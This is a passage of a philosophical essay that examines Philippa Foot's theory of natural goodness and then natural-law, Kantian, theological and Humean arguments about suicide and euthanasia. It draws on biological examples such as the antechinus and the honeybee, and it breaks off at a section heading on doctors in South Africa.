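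Bloomfield does not use this reply, because he wants ethics to remain continuous with science. He argues that a disposition can be useful in desperate circumstances and a malfunction in safe ones. Anger may have evolved because clenched fists and loud noises drive off attackers. A man who shouts at his children after a bad day at work is using it where there is no danger. This account of anger is plausible, but it doesn't answer Andreou, because a ruthless person may do very well in safe circumstances.

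### The reasoning wolf and the gangster

John McDowell's 1995 essay "Two Sorts of Naturalism" imagines a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf used to hunt with the pack because that is what wolves do, but now it can step back from the impulse and ask why it should hunt. It might prefer to idle during the hunt and still take a share of the meat. Telling it that wolves need to hunt together does not answer its question, because it can agree and point out that the others will hunt anyway.

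Gary Watson raised a similar doubt about human beings in 1990. Even if biologists or philosophers could describe a characteristically human life, he asked, why should anyone care about living it "rather than living like pigs or gangsters"? Bloomfield replies that there is a fact about which life is best for a human being, and he doubts that anyone would seriously prefer to be reckless, gluttonous, arrogant and foolish. But a successful gangster may be disciplined and shrewd, and arrogant only toward people who can't hurt him, so Bloomfield should compare two capable people, one just and one unjust.

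Foot would question what the gangster means by a reason. If he wants to know how justice will get him what he desires, he assumes that all reasons come from desires, and she saw no need to grant this. People call it foolish to risk one's whole future for a trivial pleasure, whether or not one desires the pleasure more. Foot also drew on Warren Quinn's argument that if being rational meant only satisfying one's desires efficiently, a cruel person would have to be efficiently cruel to be rational, and it would be hard to see why rationality is admirable.

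This does force the gangster to defend his own theory of reasons. But the reply works just as well without mentioning the human species. A philosopher who makes no use of natural goodness can still say that the suffering of the gangster's victims is a reason for the gangster to stop, whatever he wants. Levy (2009) argues that natural goodness is an inadequate foundation for practical rationality, and Foot's case against the gangster does not seem to depend on it. McDowell draws a similar lesson from his example of the wolf. He thinks that a good upbringing enables people to recognise reasons without deriving them from facts about their species.

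Thompson thinks the species still matters because it limits how far moral claims apply. Just as an umbrella jelly doesn't need eyes, a Martian might not need justice. He suggests that Foot and Hursthouse should accept that immoralists may be right about Martians. On his view, if such a Martian enslaved human beings, it might be reasoning well for a Martian. But if it can understand what slavery does to people, their suffering seems to be a reason for it to stop, and that reason would come from the people it harms rather than from its own form of life.

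### Disability and unusual lives

Calling people defective has an ugly history, and the theory applies the word to many people's bodies. If human beings hear, then on Thompson's rule a deaf woman is defective in that she does not hear. It does not follow that she is a bad human being. Foot bases moral judgments on the will, and she recognised that other defects may simply be bad luck.

It also does not follow that the woman's life is worse. The rule supports a judgment only about her hearing, and how much deafness affects her life depends on many other things, including whether the people around her can sign. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability is not in itself bad for people and is more like belonging to a minority. Someone who accepts Foot's theory can agree or disagree with Barnes, because "these ears do not hear" is not a judgment about how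 well a life is going. The comparison with oaks does not require defining a good life as one without natural defects. A philosopher who defined it that way would have to reject Barnes's view and tell many disabled people that they are wrong about their own lives.

The theory is also less hostile to minority ways of living than it may appear. Two women who live together and adopt a child show the love and patience that Foot thought people need. They can't conceive a child with each other, but on Foot's account a good human life need not include having children. Thompson likewise rejects the common suspicion that the theory is a first step toward condemning contraception as unnatural.

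Profound intellectual disability is a harder case because reason is central to the theory. Kirkham writes that it is not easy to say whether a human being with no rational capacity should count as human for ethical purposes. Thompson gives a clearer answer in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*. Reasoning can be characteristic of a species even if some members never develop it, just as cats are a sighted species although some are born blind. On this view, a person who will never reason is as fully human as anyone else. That is an advantage over theories that give moral standing only to rational beings, though the theory still describes her as lacking something central to human life. The theory also leaves open how other people should treat her. Being human explains why her condition counts as a disability, but her claim to care depends at least as much on what she can feel and enjoy.

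### What nature contributes

Thompson divides Foot's theory into three levels. The most abstract is that judgments about living things share a form, and that there could be a species whose members reason well only if they treat justice as a reason. The next is that human beings act on reasons of more than one type, and do not merely work out how to get what they want. The last is that justice, benevolence and prudence are among the reasons a good human being acts on. Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias* who thinks that ordinary justice holds back the strong, could accept the first two levels and reject the third.

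Callicles and Foot could therefore agree on the theory of natural defect and on every observation of human behaviour, and still disagree about whether justice is a virtue. Thompson says that people's knowledge that justice is a virtue "must be given to us from inside" rather than discovered by studying human life, and that at some level their confidence in it has no further ground. Kirkham similarly argues, though by a different route, that the human nature that virtue ethics appeals to is already an evaluative notion. A purely scientific account would face Hume's problem of deriving values from facts.

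Natural facts still affect what counts as a virtue. Sea turtles bury their eggs and leave, and the hatchlings need no care. Human babies die if nobody looks after them, so caring for children is a virtue in human beings but would be pointless in turtles. A utilitarian or a Kantian can use the same facts, though. Once good practical reasoning determines which facts about human beings count and how much, nature is no longer an independent standard that could settle a moral dispute. Foot's theory rests on nature in that it describes moral goodness as a kind of goodness in living things. Anyone using the theory to show that a practice is wrong still has to give reasons against the practice, and calling it unnatural adds nothing to those reasons.

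### Foot on when life is a good

Foot had used the idea of a normal life for a creature of a certain kind long before *Natural Goodness*. In "Euthanasia" (1977), she defined euthanasia as killing someone for that person's own good, which raises the question of when death can be good for a person. She thought the answer depends on "life coming up to some standard of normality", a phrase that Thompson quotes. She rejected the view that a life is good for someone if it contains more pleasure than pain, because people in great and lasting pain may still have good lives. She also denied that merely being alive is a benefit, even without suffering.

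Foot described that standard for human beings as a minimum of basic goods, which includes not having to work far beyond one's capacity, having the support of a family or community, more or less satisfying one's hunger, having hopes for the future, and being able to rest at night. Ordinary human life in this sense means neither average life nor perfect health. Hunger does not become part of the standard because most people go hungry in a long famine. A man who is paralysed and often in pain may have a family who love him and a grandchild he hopes to see, and on her account his life can still be a good to him. A woman who is permanently unconscious does not suffer, but she can enjoy none of these goods, and it is hard to see how further life benefits her.

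The list is plausible, and people arrive at it by thinking about what makes life worth having. Biology alone would not produce it, since the unconscious woman's heart and lungs may work well. The list is also only a rough guide to individual cases. A hermit may not want a community, and someone with every item on the list may find life unbearable because of an illness the list does not mention. In either case a doctor would need to know how the patient sees his own life.

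Foot did not think the standard settles whether euthanasia is permissible. Charity, in her sense of concern for another person's good, requires that death really be better for the person, and the list helps to answer that. Justice requires respect for the person's rights, so a doctor may not kill a patient who wants to live, even if the patient would be better off dead. A patient who asks to die can waive this right, much as an owner can let someone destroy his property. But if he asks only because he fears being a burden, Foot thought that, other things being equal, death would not be for his good. She was also reluctant to support wider legalisation because she was concerned about how euthanasia would work in practice.

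## The natural inclination to stay alive

Foot denied that merely being alive is a benefit. An older argument gives life more weight because it starts from the observation that living things try to stay alive. It comes from the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, the central figure in the natural law tradition, which holds that people can know basic moral norms by reasoning about the goods toward which human nature inclines. In a philosophy textbook, Arandia gives a simpler and less careful version than Aquinas's own, in which suicide is evil because it violates the natural inclination to self-preservation.

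### Aquinas on inclinations

In *The Natural Law*, one of the questions that make up his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas held that all reasoning about what to do starts from the principle that good is to be done and pursued and evil avoided. He compared it to the principle that nobody should affirm and deny the same thing at once. Both are too basic to derive from anything else. The principle does not specify which things are good, and for that Aquinas turned to natural inclinations, which he put in three ranks:

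- Human beings share with everything that exists an inclination to stay in existence.
- They share with other animals an inclination to mate and raise their young.
- As rational beings, they have an inclination to know the truth about God and to live in society.

Aquinas thought that reason naturally recognises the objects of these inclinations as goods to pursue. But he added that inclinations belong to natural law only insofar as reason regulates them, so a man cannot justify what he does in a rage by saying that anger is natural.

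The argument about suicide comes in a later question, *Homicide*, where Aquinas gives three reasons against it. The first is that everything naturally loves itself, and therefore keeps itself in existence and resists destruction as far as it can. A person who ends his own life acts against this inclination and against charity, the love that he owes himself. The other two reasons are that he injures his community and that life is a gift over which God keeps authority. Written out, the argument from inclination runs:

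1. Human beings, like everything else, have a natural inclination to stay in existence.
2. Natural inclinations point to goods that reason must respect.
3. A person who ends his own life acts against the good to which this inclination points.
4. So it is wrong to end one's own life.

The second line is the bridge premise, and "respect" is ambiguous in it. It could mean giving life a good deal of weight or never acting against it. Aquinas's conclusion that suicide is "altogether illicit" requires the stronger meaning. Yet he also held that the more specific a moral rule is, the more exceptions it has. For example, people ought to return what someone has left with them for safekeeping, but not if the owner wants it back to attack their country. The argument from inclination does not explain why the rule against ending one's life has no such exceptions. Aquinas may have been relying on his other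 two reasons, especially the one about God.

### Do living things always try to survive?

The first premise is false as a claim about all living things. Antechinuses are small, insect-eating Australian marsupials. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero-Gómez, 2026) describes how the males mate during a single period of a few days, at about eleven months old, and die within three weeks. Testosterone sets off an uncontrolled rise in stress hormones. The males stop eating and sleeping, search constantly for females and mate for 12 to 14 hours at a time, while their muscles waste and their immune systems collapse. Males that never mate die too, and only castrated ones can survive. The females live in the same places and share nests with the males, but can live for two years and breed twice.

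*Sperm competition drives the evolution of suicidal reproduction in mammals* attributes the males' deaths to competition between sperm. Females mate with several males, whose sperm then compete, so a male that puts all its effort into one breeding season can leave more offspring than a male that holds some back. The paper rejects the earlier view of some biologists that the males died to leave more food for their young.

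Honeybee workers that sting a large animal die for a different reason. According to *Appetite for self-destruction*, the sting tears away from the worker's body, keeps pulsating, delivers more venom and releases a chemical that alarms other bees. Bumblebees lack this adaptation, according to *Envenomation Leads to Venom Protein Reduction and a Recovery Period*, so a bee can sting without dying. Workers typically have no offspring of their own, and natural selection can favour a fatal defence of the hive if it raises their inclusive fitness more than a defence they survived would.

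Sun, Haynes and Zhou (2018), in *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects*, give further examples. Workers of one Brazilian ant species close the nest from the outside at night to protect it from predators, and die as a result. Sick workers of another species leave the nest before they die, which protects the others from infection. Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, found that sick worker pupae give off a chemical signal that causes other ants to kill them.

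Cases like the antechinus are uncommon. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez found reports of about 5,000 animal species in which one or both sexes breed only once. That is half a per cent of named animal species, and not all of the 5,000 have a built-in death. Most animals avoid danger, because an animal that stays alive can usually go on reproducing or helping its relatives.

A defender of Aquinas can reasonably give up the claim about all living things and keep the claim about human beings, nearly all of whom have a strong drive to stay alive. The first premise is then plausible. But the biology also casts doubt on the bridge premise, because an evolved desire, including the wish to live, does not guarantee that what people want is good. Suppose that men had evolved like antechinuses and died soon after first becoming fathers. A doctor who prevented this would interfere with the natural course of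 a man's life, but she would be right to do it, because the men would gain years with their children and friends.

### Overriding an inclination

The bluntest statement of the bridge premise is in a 1530 lecture by the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, translated in *Francisco de Vitoria*, part of Ethics of Suicide's online collection of historical texts. Vitoria argued that acting against a natural human inclination is a sin, and that suicide is therefore a sin. He listed seven arguments from theologians who disagreed. One was that people naturally desire pleasure, which is not always virtuous. Another was that virtue takes effort, which it would not if people were already inclined toward it.

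Vitoria replied that natural inclinations come directly from God. If a stone sinned by falling, he said, the sin would be God's, since God made it heavy. Likewise, if human beings had a natural inclination to evil, God would be to blame, and Vitoria thought it impious to blame God.

Even if God did make human nature, this reply does not establish the claim he needs, that people do wrong whenever they act against a natural inclination. At most it shows that they do nothing wrong when they follow one. A mother who gets up at night to feed her baby acts against a natural inclination to sleep, and sleep is a good thing. Good inclinations conflict all the time, so people have to override some of them.

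Aquinas's second rank of inclinations raises the same difficulty. As a friar he had vowed not to marry, which went against the inclination to mate and have children. Elsewhere in the *Summa* he explains that everyone has to eat, but that the duty to have children falls on humanity as a whole, so it is enough if some people fulfil it. This distinction is sensible, but Aquinas could not draw it from the inclinations alone, because people have both. He had to consider what would happen if one person, or everybody, ignored each of them. A person who asks whether he may act against the inclination to live must also consider what his death would mean for him and for others.

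Aquinas considers someone who wants to die to escape the miseries of this life. He answers that death is the greatest of these miseries, so the person would be choosing a greater evil to avoid a lesser one. Vitoria defended Aquinas's conclusion that suicide is wrong, but he did not accept this argument in every case. He thought existence was good in itself, but allowed that for someone in extreme wretchedness "nonexistence might be better". He said such a person is not mistaken in wishing not to exist, though acting on the wish would still be wrong. If Vitoria is right, the inclination to live does not always point to what is better for the person, and the prohibition on suicide must have some other basis. Vitoria appealed to God's authority over life, the duty to the community and the commandment against killing.

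The drive to live still matters as evidence, because losing it can be a sign that someone is ill or in a crisis. The wish to die often passes with time and help, and he probably has a life ahead of him that he will be glad of. That is a strong reason to protect him and treat whatever is wrong. It would be just as strong if most animals gave up their lives to reproduce or to defend their colony, as male antechinuses and worker honeybees do.

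### Kant on self-love

Immanuel Kant also argued from the natural tendency to stay alive, although he denied that morality rests on natural inclinations. Ethics of Suicide's *Immanuel Kant* collects his main discussions of suicide. In his lectures he asked how a human being could use freedom to destroy himself, when even an injured tree seeks its own preservation. The better-known argument is in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant held that people may act only on a maxim, or personal principle, that they could will to be a universal law. He imagined a man in despair who asks whether his maxim passes this test:

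1. The man's maxim is to shorten his life, out of self-love, when a longer one threatens more evil than satisfaction.
2. If this were a law of nature, self-love would lead people to end their lives in those circumstances.
3. But the purpose of self-love is to further life.
4. A system of nature in which the same feeling both furthered and destroyed life would contradict itself.
5. So the maxim could not be a law of nature, and it is wrong to act on it.

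Few of Kant's readers accept this argument. Uleman (2016), in *No King and No Torture*, quotes Henry Allison's remark that its failure is "one of the few truly non-contentious claims in Kant scholarship". The argument lacks the kind of contradiction found in Kant's example of a false promise. If everyone who needed money falsely promised to repay it, nobody would believe such promises, and making one would no longer work. The despairing man, however, could still act on his maxim if everyone else did. The only contradiction in his case is between what self-love would do and what it is for, and that depends on the third step.

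*About the Groundwork* concludes that Kant assumed nature aims at its own continuation. As Uleman points out, Kant's own philosophy makes this assumption hard to defend. Kant thought that scientists can usefully look for purposes in nature, but that when something such as a tapeworm does not fit the purposes they have in mind, they should change their account rather than call the thing unnatural. A feeling that usually preserves life but sometimes leads people to end it would be a puzzle for such an account, but not a contradiction. Nature evidently can contain such an arrangement, since in the antechinus the hormone that drives a male to reproduce also sets off the process that kills him.

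Alvaro (2021), in *God and Kant's Suicide Maxim*, defends the argument by supposing that God created a nature that preserves itself. This supplies the purpose the argument lacked, but only for people who already believe that God has a purpose.

Uleman tries to save the argument without assuming that nature has a purpose. She takes "nature" to mean a community of people living under moral law. Such a community can get its members to obey in two ways, through their respect for rational beings and through their ordinary fears and desires, above all the desire to live. She argues that someone determined to die has rejected both, and that a community in which everyone accepted his maxim would therefore have nothing to hold it together.

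This is closer to Kant's general approach, but it seems untrue of many of the people it describes. A man with a painful terminal illness may want to die and still keep his promises, provide for his family and fear further pain. Kant's maxim also applies only when a person expects more evil than satisfaction from living longer, so most people would not act on it and would want to live as much as before.

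Kant had other arguments against suicide that do not mention natural purpose. In the *Groundwork*, he says that a person who ends his life to escape a difficult situation treats himself merely as a means to a tolerable condition, when he ought to treat humanity, in himself and in others, as an end. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he adds that such a person does what he can to remove morality itself from the world, because he destroys a being capable of it. Edwards (2022), in *Kant On Suicide*, objects that a soldier who dies nobly also removes a moral being from the world, and Kant admired such soldiers. On treating oneself as an end, Uleman notes that many people have thought that integrity and self-respect can sometimes require a person to die. Kant's remaining claim is that people owe respect to their own capacity for reason. This is a serious claim about dignity, but facts about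 self-preservation do not help to answer whether ending one's life always violates that dignity.

### Life as a basic good

In the twentieth century some Catholic philosophers rebuilt natural law so that it would not depend on inferences from nature. Germain Grisez began this work with *The First Principle of Practical Reason* (1965), a study of Aquinas's question on natural law. Grisez describes a common interpretation in which people learn that they should do good, examine human nature to find out which actions fit it, and deduce their duties from the result. He thought this misread Aquinas. "Nature is not natural law", he wrote. He argued that people's tendencies make certain actions possible and attractive, but the precepts of natural law come from reason when it takes the objects of those tendencies as ends to pursue.

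Grisez gives curiosity as one example. A psychologist may observe that people are curious and go no further, but someone who is wondering what to do can see that finding things out is worth doing. His own curiosity gives him the chance to understand this about knowledge, and he does not deduce it from the psychologist's observation.

The Australian legal philosopher John Finnis developed this view in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), which lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory* gives a slightly different list that includes work and marriage, but life is on both lists. Finnis held that the value of these goods is self-evident, not inferred from human nature or anything else. In his view, anyone with enough experience to understand them can see that they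 are worth having for their own sake.

The argument against suicide then becomes that life is a basic good, that it is always wrong to choose directly against a basic good, and that a person who intends his own death chooses directly against life.

This version has several advantages. Finnis does not derive an "ought" from an "is", because he starts from a claim about what is worth pursuing. The antechinus is no objection, since he makes no claim about what animals generally do. Life can also still be a reason to act for someone who has lost the wish to live. Replying to a critic in *A Critique of the New Natural Law Theory*, Grisez says that basic goods give people reasons to act whether or not they find them attractive. An argument that relied on a felt drive to live would be least useful to the people it was meant for, because their drive has weakened or gone.

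The main drawback is that defenders of this view can say little to people, such as Foot, who do not find the starting point self-evident. Finnis argued that people who seriously deny that knowledge is worth having refute themselves, since they evidently think their denial is a truth worth knowing. No similar argument shows that life is good apart from everything a person does and enjoys in it.

David Oderberg, who also defends natural law, objects to the method itself. In *The Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Law*, Oderberg (2020) calls it "agent-centered" because it starts from people's reasons for acting. He thinks the theory should start from the world and what human beings are. Grisez and Finnis did give up the older view that human nature explains why these things and not others are good for human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics*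 says that for Aquinas no being could share human nature without being bound by natural law. Finnis can agree that the basic goods fulfil human nature, but on his view people learn what fulfils it by first recognising what is good. So, as with Foot's theory, studying nature cannot settle a dispute about what is good.

The rule against choosing directly against a basic good also needs its own defence. Finnis argued that nobody can measure the basic goods against one another, so nobody can show that a benefit outweighs the destruction of one of them. But without a common measure, nobody can show that the benefit doesn't outweigh it either. Freedom from pain is on neither list, though it matters most to some dying patients.

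### Intending death and accepting it

Martyrs and rescuers seem to be counterexamples to all these arguments. A woman who swims through dangerous water to reach a drowning child acts against the inclination to stay alive, and people admire her for it. Aquinas, Vitoria and Kant all admired such acts, and they replied that people who do them accept death without intending it.

In his discussion of self-defence, Aquinas argued that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. A man may fight off an attacker, even if the attacker dies, provided he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later writers developed this into the doctrine of double effect, which doctors and philosophers use in arguments about killing and letting die.

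Vitoria applied the idea to people who give up their own lives. He thought that if two starving people have enough bread for one, its owner may give it to the other, and that a shipwrecked man may give up his place on a raft to save a friend. He also discussed Eleazar, a soldier in the Bible who attacked an elephant that he believed was carrying the enemy king. Eleazar knew that the elephant would fall on him and kill him, as it did, but his aim was to save his people. Vitoria used the same reasoning to excuse Samson, who brought a building down on his enemies and himself, whereas Aquinas had followed Augustine in supposing that God had secretly commanded it. Kant similarly called soldiers who die in battle "victims of fate", and said that an act is suicide if the person intends to destroy himself.

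The distinction depends on whether death is part of the person's plan, not on whether we admire the person. If the swimmer reaches the child and both survive, she has done everything she set out to do, because her death was never part of the plan and would do nothing to save the child. If a man tries to end his life to escape pain and survives, his plan has failed, even if he says he wanted only the relief, because death was his means of getting it.

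However, the distinction changes the argument it was meant to protect. Aquinas described an inclination to stay in existence and to resist destruction as far as possible. The swimmer acts against that inclination whatever she intends, and a person who cared only about following it would stay on the beach. The bridge premise must therefore be that people may never intend to destroy the good to which the inclination points, though they may knowingly bring about its loss for a good enough reason. Finnis and Grisez say roughly this. It may be true, but it is a principle about intention, and nobody could learn it by observing what humans or other animals are inclined to do.

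This principle also gives an uncomfortable result in a case that Kant raised and left open. A man bitten by a rabid dog felt the disease beginning, believed that nobody recovered from it, and ended his life so that he would not harm others in his madness. His death was his means of protecting them, so by this principle he did wrong. Yet his motive was much like the swimmer's, and he gave up far less, since he believed he would soon die anyway. Anyone who condemns what he did has to explain why it is wrong to intend death even for the sake of others, and the natural inclination to live, which he shared with nearly everyone, does not explain it.

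## God's will and the ending of life

Aquinas's third argument against suicide is that life is God's gift and only God may decide when it ends. This argument does not depend on what people are inclined to do. Jewish, Christian and Muslim writers have all made similar arguments, but some call life a gift, some call human beings God's property, and some say that people hold their lives in trust. The choice of comparison matters because a man may throw away a coat a friend gave him, but not one he is looking after for a friend.

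### Gift, property and trust

In the *Summa* article *Whether it is lawful to kill oneself?*, Aquinas compares a person who ends his own life to someone who wrongs a master by killing his slave, and to someone who judges a case that nobody has entrusted to him. Although Aquinas begins with life as God's gift, he relies mostly on God's ownership and authority.

He needed to, because the idea of a gift doesn't support his conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide points out that a gift normally belongs to the person who receives it, and the giver has no further say in what happens to it. Throwing away a valuable present may be foolish or ungrateful, but it is not theft. Ending one's life need not even be ungrateful, since a dying woman can be thankful for seventy good years and still not want a last month of pain.

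The English philosopher John Locke openly based his case against suicide on God's ownership of people. In *The Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that people are God's "workmanship" and therefore God's property, made to last as long as God pleases, not as long as other people please. Nobody, he concluded, may destroy himself or wilfully leave the "station" where God has put him. Locke's purpose was political. In his theory, God's ownership protects people from one another, and since nobody has the right to take his own life, nobody can give that right to a ruler or sell himself into slavery.

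The encyclopedia lists several objections to the view that God owns human life. Beings with free will are an odd sort of property. A God who lacks nothing loses nothing when a human life ends, and a loving God might let someone in great suffering die. People may also destroy property to escape serious harm, as when someone saves himself from a bomb by shutting it in a neighbour's car. The objection about loss is weak, because a trespasser who does no damage still wrongs the owner. The objection about love is better, because we cannot infer what God wants from God's ownership alone.

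Jewish and Muslim writers often compare life to something held in trust. A rabbinic commentary on the Book of Proverbs tells how the two sons of Rabbi Meir died on the Sabbath. His wife waited until evening and then asked him whether she should return a deposit now that its owner had come for it. He said she should, and she took him to see their sons. In his twelfth-century code of Jewish law, Maimonides used a similar idea to conclude that a court may not let a murderer pay to escape punishment, even if the victim's family agrees. His reason was that the victim's life belonged to God and not to the family.

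Muslim writers on medicine often call life an *amana*, a trust from God. Al-Bukhari's ninth-century collection of reports about the Prophet Muhammad includes one in which God condemns a wounded man for hastening his own death. Muslims also cite the Qur'an's command "do not kill yourselves", although many commentators take the Arabic to mean "do not kill one another".

The idea that life is held in trust fits what most believers think about medicine better than the idea that life is a gift. Someone who looks after a house for its owner should keep it in good repair and may not pull it down. Likewise, a person who holds his life in trust has a duty to see a doctor and a duty not to end his life.

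*Returning the Gift of Life* objects that arguments of this kind are incoherent. Taken literally, a gift of life has no recipient, because nobody exists beforehand to receive it. If the gift is only an analogy and human existence is finite, God cannot punish people for ending their lives, because they no longer exist. But an act can be wrong even if nobody can punish it. A caretaker who wrecked a house and then vanished for good would still have wronged the owner. It is harder to explain how people know the terms on which God has entrusted life to them. A caretaker gets his instructions from the owner and can't work them out just by looking at the house.

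### Hume's argument

David Hume wrote the best-known reply to these arguments around 1755. He had it printed in a book of essays, but early copies alarmed influential readers, and he and his printer removed it before publication. In 1783, seven years after his death, it appeared under his name in an unauthorised edition, *Essays on Suicide and the Immortality of the Soul*, with hostile notes by an anonymous editor.

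If suicide is wrong, argued Hume, in *Of Suicide*, it must breach a duty to God, to other people or to oneself. Most of the essay is about God, and that part of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. God governs the world through general laws and does not decide each event separately.
2. The powers of human beings and other animals also come from God, who has left people to use their own judgment in seeking happiness and safety.
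3. Whenever people use these powers, they change what would otherwise have happened. So changing the course of events does not in itself usurp God's role.
4. Human lives depend on the same general laws as everything else, and there is no sign that God has reserved the timing of death for himself.
5. If he had, saving a life would usurp his role as much as ending one.
6. Saving a life does not usurp God's role.
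7. So a person who ends his own life does not usurp it either.

Many of Hume's religious readers could have accepted the first step. *Hume and the Laws of Nature* traces his idea of a law of nature to earlier thinkers who regarded such laws as God's general volitions.

In the fifth step, Hume imagines a stone falling toward his head. If he turns it aside, he lives longer than he would have if the laws of motion had taken their course. Anyone who thinks God fixed the time of each death by those laws would have to say that Hume defied God by saving himself.

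Hume also gives examples of practices that people thought impious. The Romans, he says, objected to diverting rivers. In his own time, doctors inoculated people against smallpox by giving them what they hoped would be a mild case, and religious critics in France complained that this usurped the business of providence. Hume asks why it isn't also impious to build houses, farm the land or sail the sea. He argues that all these acts are "equally innocent or equally criminal", because in each case people use powers that God gave them to change the course of nature.

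His opponents must therefore say either that every change to the natural course of events usurps God's role, which would make medicine and farming wrong, or that only some changes do, in which case they need a way to tell which ones. Studying nature will not give them one, because a diverted river obeys the laws of motion just as an undiverted one does.

The argument succeeds against anyone who says that suicide is wrong because it changes when a person would otherwise have died. But Hume goes on to suggest that everyone therefore has "the free disposal of his own life", and this does not follow. An act that doesn't usurp God's role may still be wrong for some other reason. Building a house isn't impious, for example, but it is wrong to build one on a neighbour's land.

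### Replies to Hume

The fifth step is the easiest to attack. An owner may let a tenant repair a house but not demolish it, so a tenant who repairs it has not claimed the right to demolish it. Aquinas had similarly thought that people may govern the affairs of this life by their own free will, but that the passage from this life to the next is under God's power alone. If God has set terms like these, a person who ends his own life breaks them, but a doctor who saves a patient does not.

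This shows that there could be a difference between saving life and ending it, but not that God has made one. A believer might take the body's ability to heal wounds and fight infection as evidence that its maker wanted it to last, but bodies also age and die. The male antechinus's own hormones kill it. Someone who treats healing but not ageing as an instruction from God has already decided what God wants.

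Another reply is that God may permit an act without approving of it. This reply applies to Hume's answer to the comparison between a human being and a sentry. The comparison goes back at least to Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates discusses the idea that the gods have placed people at a guard-post. Hume says that he owes his birth to a long chain of causes, many of them human choices. He argues that if providence guided those choices, it must also consent to his death, even if it is voluntary. So when he is tired of life, he may conclude that God has recalled him from his post.

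By this reasoning a murderer could say that God consented to the victim's death. The Open University's *Assessing Hume's views* similarly objects that Hume's view of providence would make God responsible for the acts of every cruel ruler. But Hume thinks people can tell that God disapproves of acts that harm society, because they naturally feel remorse when they commit such acts and blame others who do. On his view, murder is therefore wrong because of the harm it does, not because it disturbs God's plan.

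That is a reasonable answer, but if God can let a murder happen and still disapprove of it, God can also disapprove of a suicide. Hume therefore has to give up the claim that a person who is tired of life has been recalled by God. He also has to explain why so many people have felt that suicide is wrong, since he treats such feelings as evidence of God's will. He would call this feeling superstition, but then he needs a way to tell genuine moral feelings from superstitious ones, and the obvious way is to ask whether the act does harm.

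The best reply is that God has told people where the line is by a specific command, so believers do not need to find it in nature. Augustine found such a command in "Thou shalt not kill". He noticed that the commandment against false witness mentions one's neighbour and the commandment against killing does not, and he concluded that the ban on killing also covers killing oneself.

Hume disagreed, writing in a note at the end of his essay that no text in scripture forbids suicide. He said that the commandment concerns only the killing of others, and that everyone reads exceptions into it, since Christian magistrates execute criminals. The 1783 editor called this an "impious slander" and cited the biblical warnings against murderers. But those warnings apply to suicide only if suicide is a kind of murder, which was the point in dispute. The English poet and clergyman John Donne had argued on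 Christian grounds, around 1607, that suicide is not always sinful. According to the encyclopedia, he observed that the Bible does not clearly condemn it and that Christians accept killing in war and honour martyrs.

Even if Augustine was right about the commandment, this reply no longer relies on nature. A command can forbid any act, whether or not nature gives a reason to avoid it. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe that the Bible forbids them, although transfusions save lives and the prohibition could not be learned from studying blood. A believer who accepts a scriptural command against suicide may have a good reason to obey it, but he has learned it from revelation and not from how living things behave. The command also gives no reason against suicide to someone who does not accept the revelation.

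### Harm to others and to oneself

Hume's arguments about duties to other people and oneself are much weaker. He claims that a person who dies does no harm to society and only stops doing good, and that someone who has become a burden may even deserve praise for ending his life. This ignores families and friends, who may grieve for the rest of their lives. It also takes a person's belief that he is a burden at face value. People in despair often believe this when those who love them would do almost anything to keep them. As the 1783 editor said, nobody is in a position to judge his own importance, and a person in great sorrow doesn't know how soon it may pass.

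Hume also says that nobody ever gave up a life that was worth keeping, because the natural fear of death is too strong. This is false, because the wish to die often passes, and most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. So even if Hume is right that suicide does not usurp God's role, other people have strong reasons to step in and help.

The editor also objected that if a man may end his own life, he may authorise somebody else to end it for him, and that no law could then punish the killing of an innocent person. That conclusion goes too far, because a murder victim has not authorised anything. But the editor was right that whether a person may end his own life bears on whether he may authorise somebody else to do it, as in assisted dying. Locke had also connected the two questions when he argued that a person can't give others a power over his life that he does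 not have himself.

### Recent Catholic teaching

The Catholic Church still teaches that life is a gift over which God keeps authority. In 2020 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican office responsible for doctrine, published *Samaritanus bonus*, a letter on the care of dying patients. According to the letter, anyone who ends a patient's life at the patient's request takes "the place of God in deciding the moment of death". The Congregation calls euthanasia wrong in every circumstance and laws that permit it gravely unjust, but it accepts that a patient who asks for it in anguish may bear little or no guilt.

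It also says that a dying patient may refuse treatment that would bring only a short or painful extension of life. Hume might ask why such a refusal does not also decide the moment of death. A patient who turns down another operation may well die sooner, and a doctor who restarts a patient's heart changes when that patient dies. The Congregation answers by defining euthanasia as an act or omission that causes death, by its nature or by intention, in order to end suffering. Whether that distinction is sound, the need for it shows that the phrase about taking God's place is not enough to identify which acts are wrong.

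The Congregation says that "right reason" can recognise the value of human life and that faith confirms it. One of its arguments, like Locke's, compares death with slavery. It holds that nobody may kill a person who asks to die, just as nobody may enslave a person who asks to become a slave. The comparison shows that consent is not always enough. Critics can point out that a master can use a slave for his own purposes for decades, whereas a doctor who helps a dying patient to die is supposed to be serving the patient's. Defenders can reply that death, like slavery, takes away every later chance to choose.

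The Vatican's declaration *Dignitas infinita* (2024) emphasizes dignity. It objects to the phrase "death with dignity" on the grounds that sick people do not lose their dignity by suffering, and it says that helping someone to end his life offends against his dignity even if he wants the help. Quoting Pope Francis, it adds that this principle concerns everyone, "not just Christians or believers". It also says that the death penalty violates human dignity in all circumstances, whereas Aquinas thought that public authorities may execute wrongdoers because they have the authority to judge them.

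Hume's argument doesn't apply to this version, which makes no claim about the natural course of events. But a supporter of assisted dying can agree that patients never lose their dignity and say that this is why others should respect their decisions. The Vatican would reply that respecting a person means respecting that person's life. Both sides accept that every patient has dignity, so that claim doesn't settle their disagreement, which is about whether respecting someone always rules out helping them to die. Kant's argument about dignity left a similar question open.

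### Doctors in South Africa

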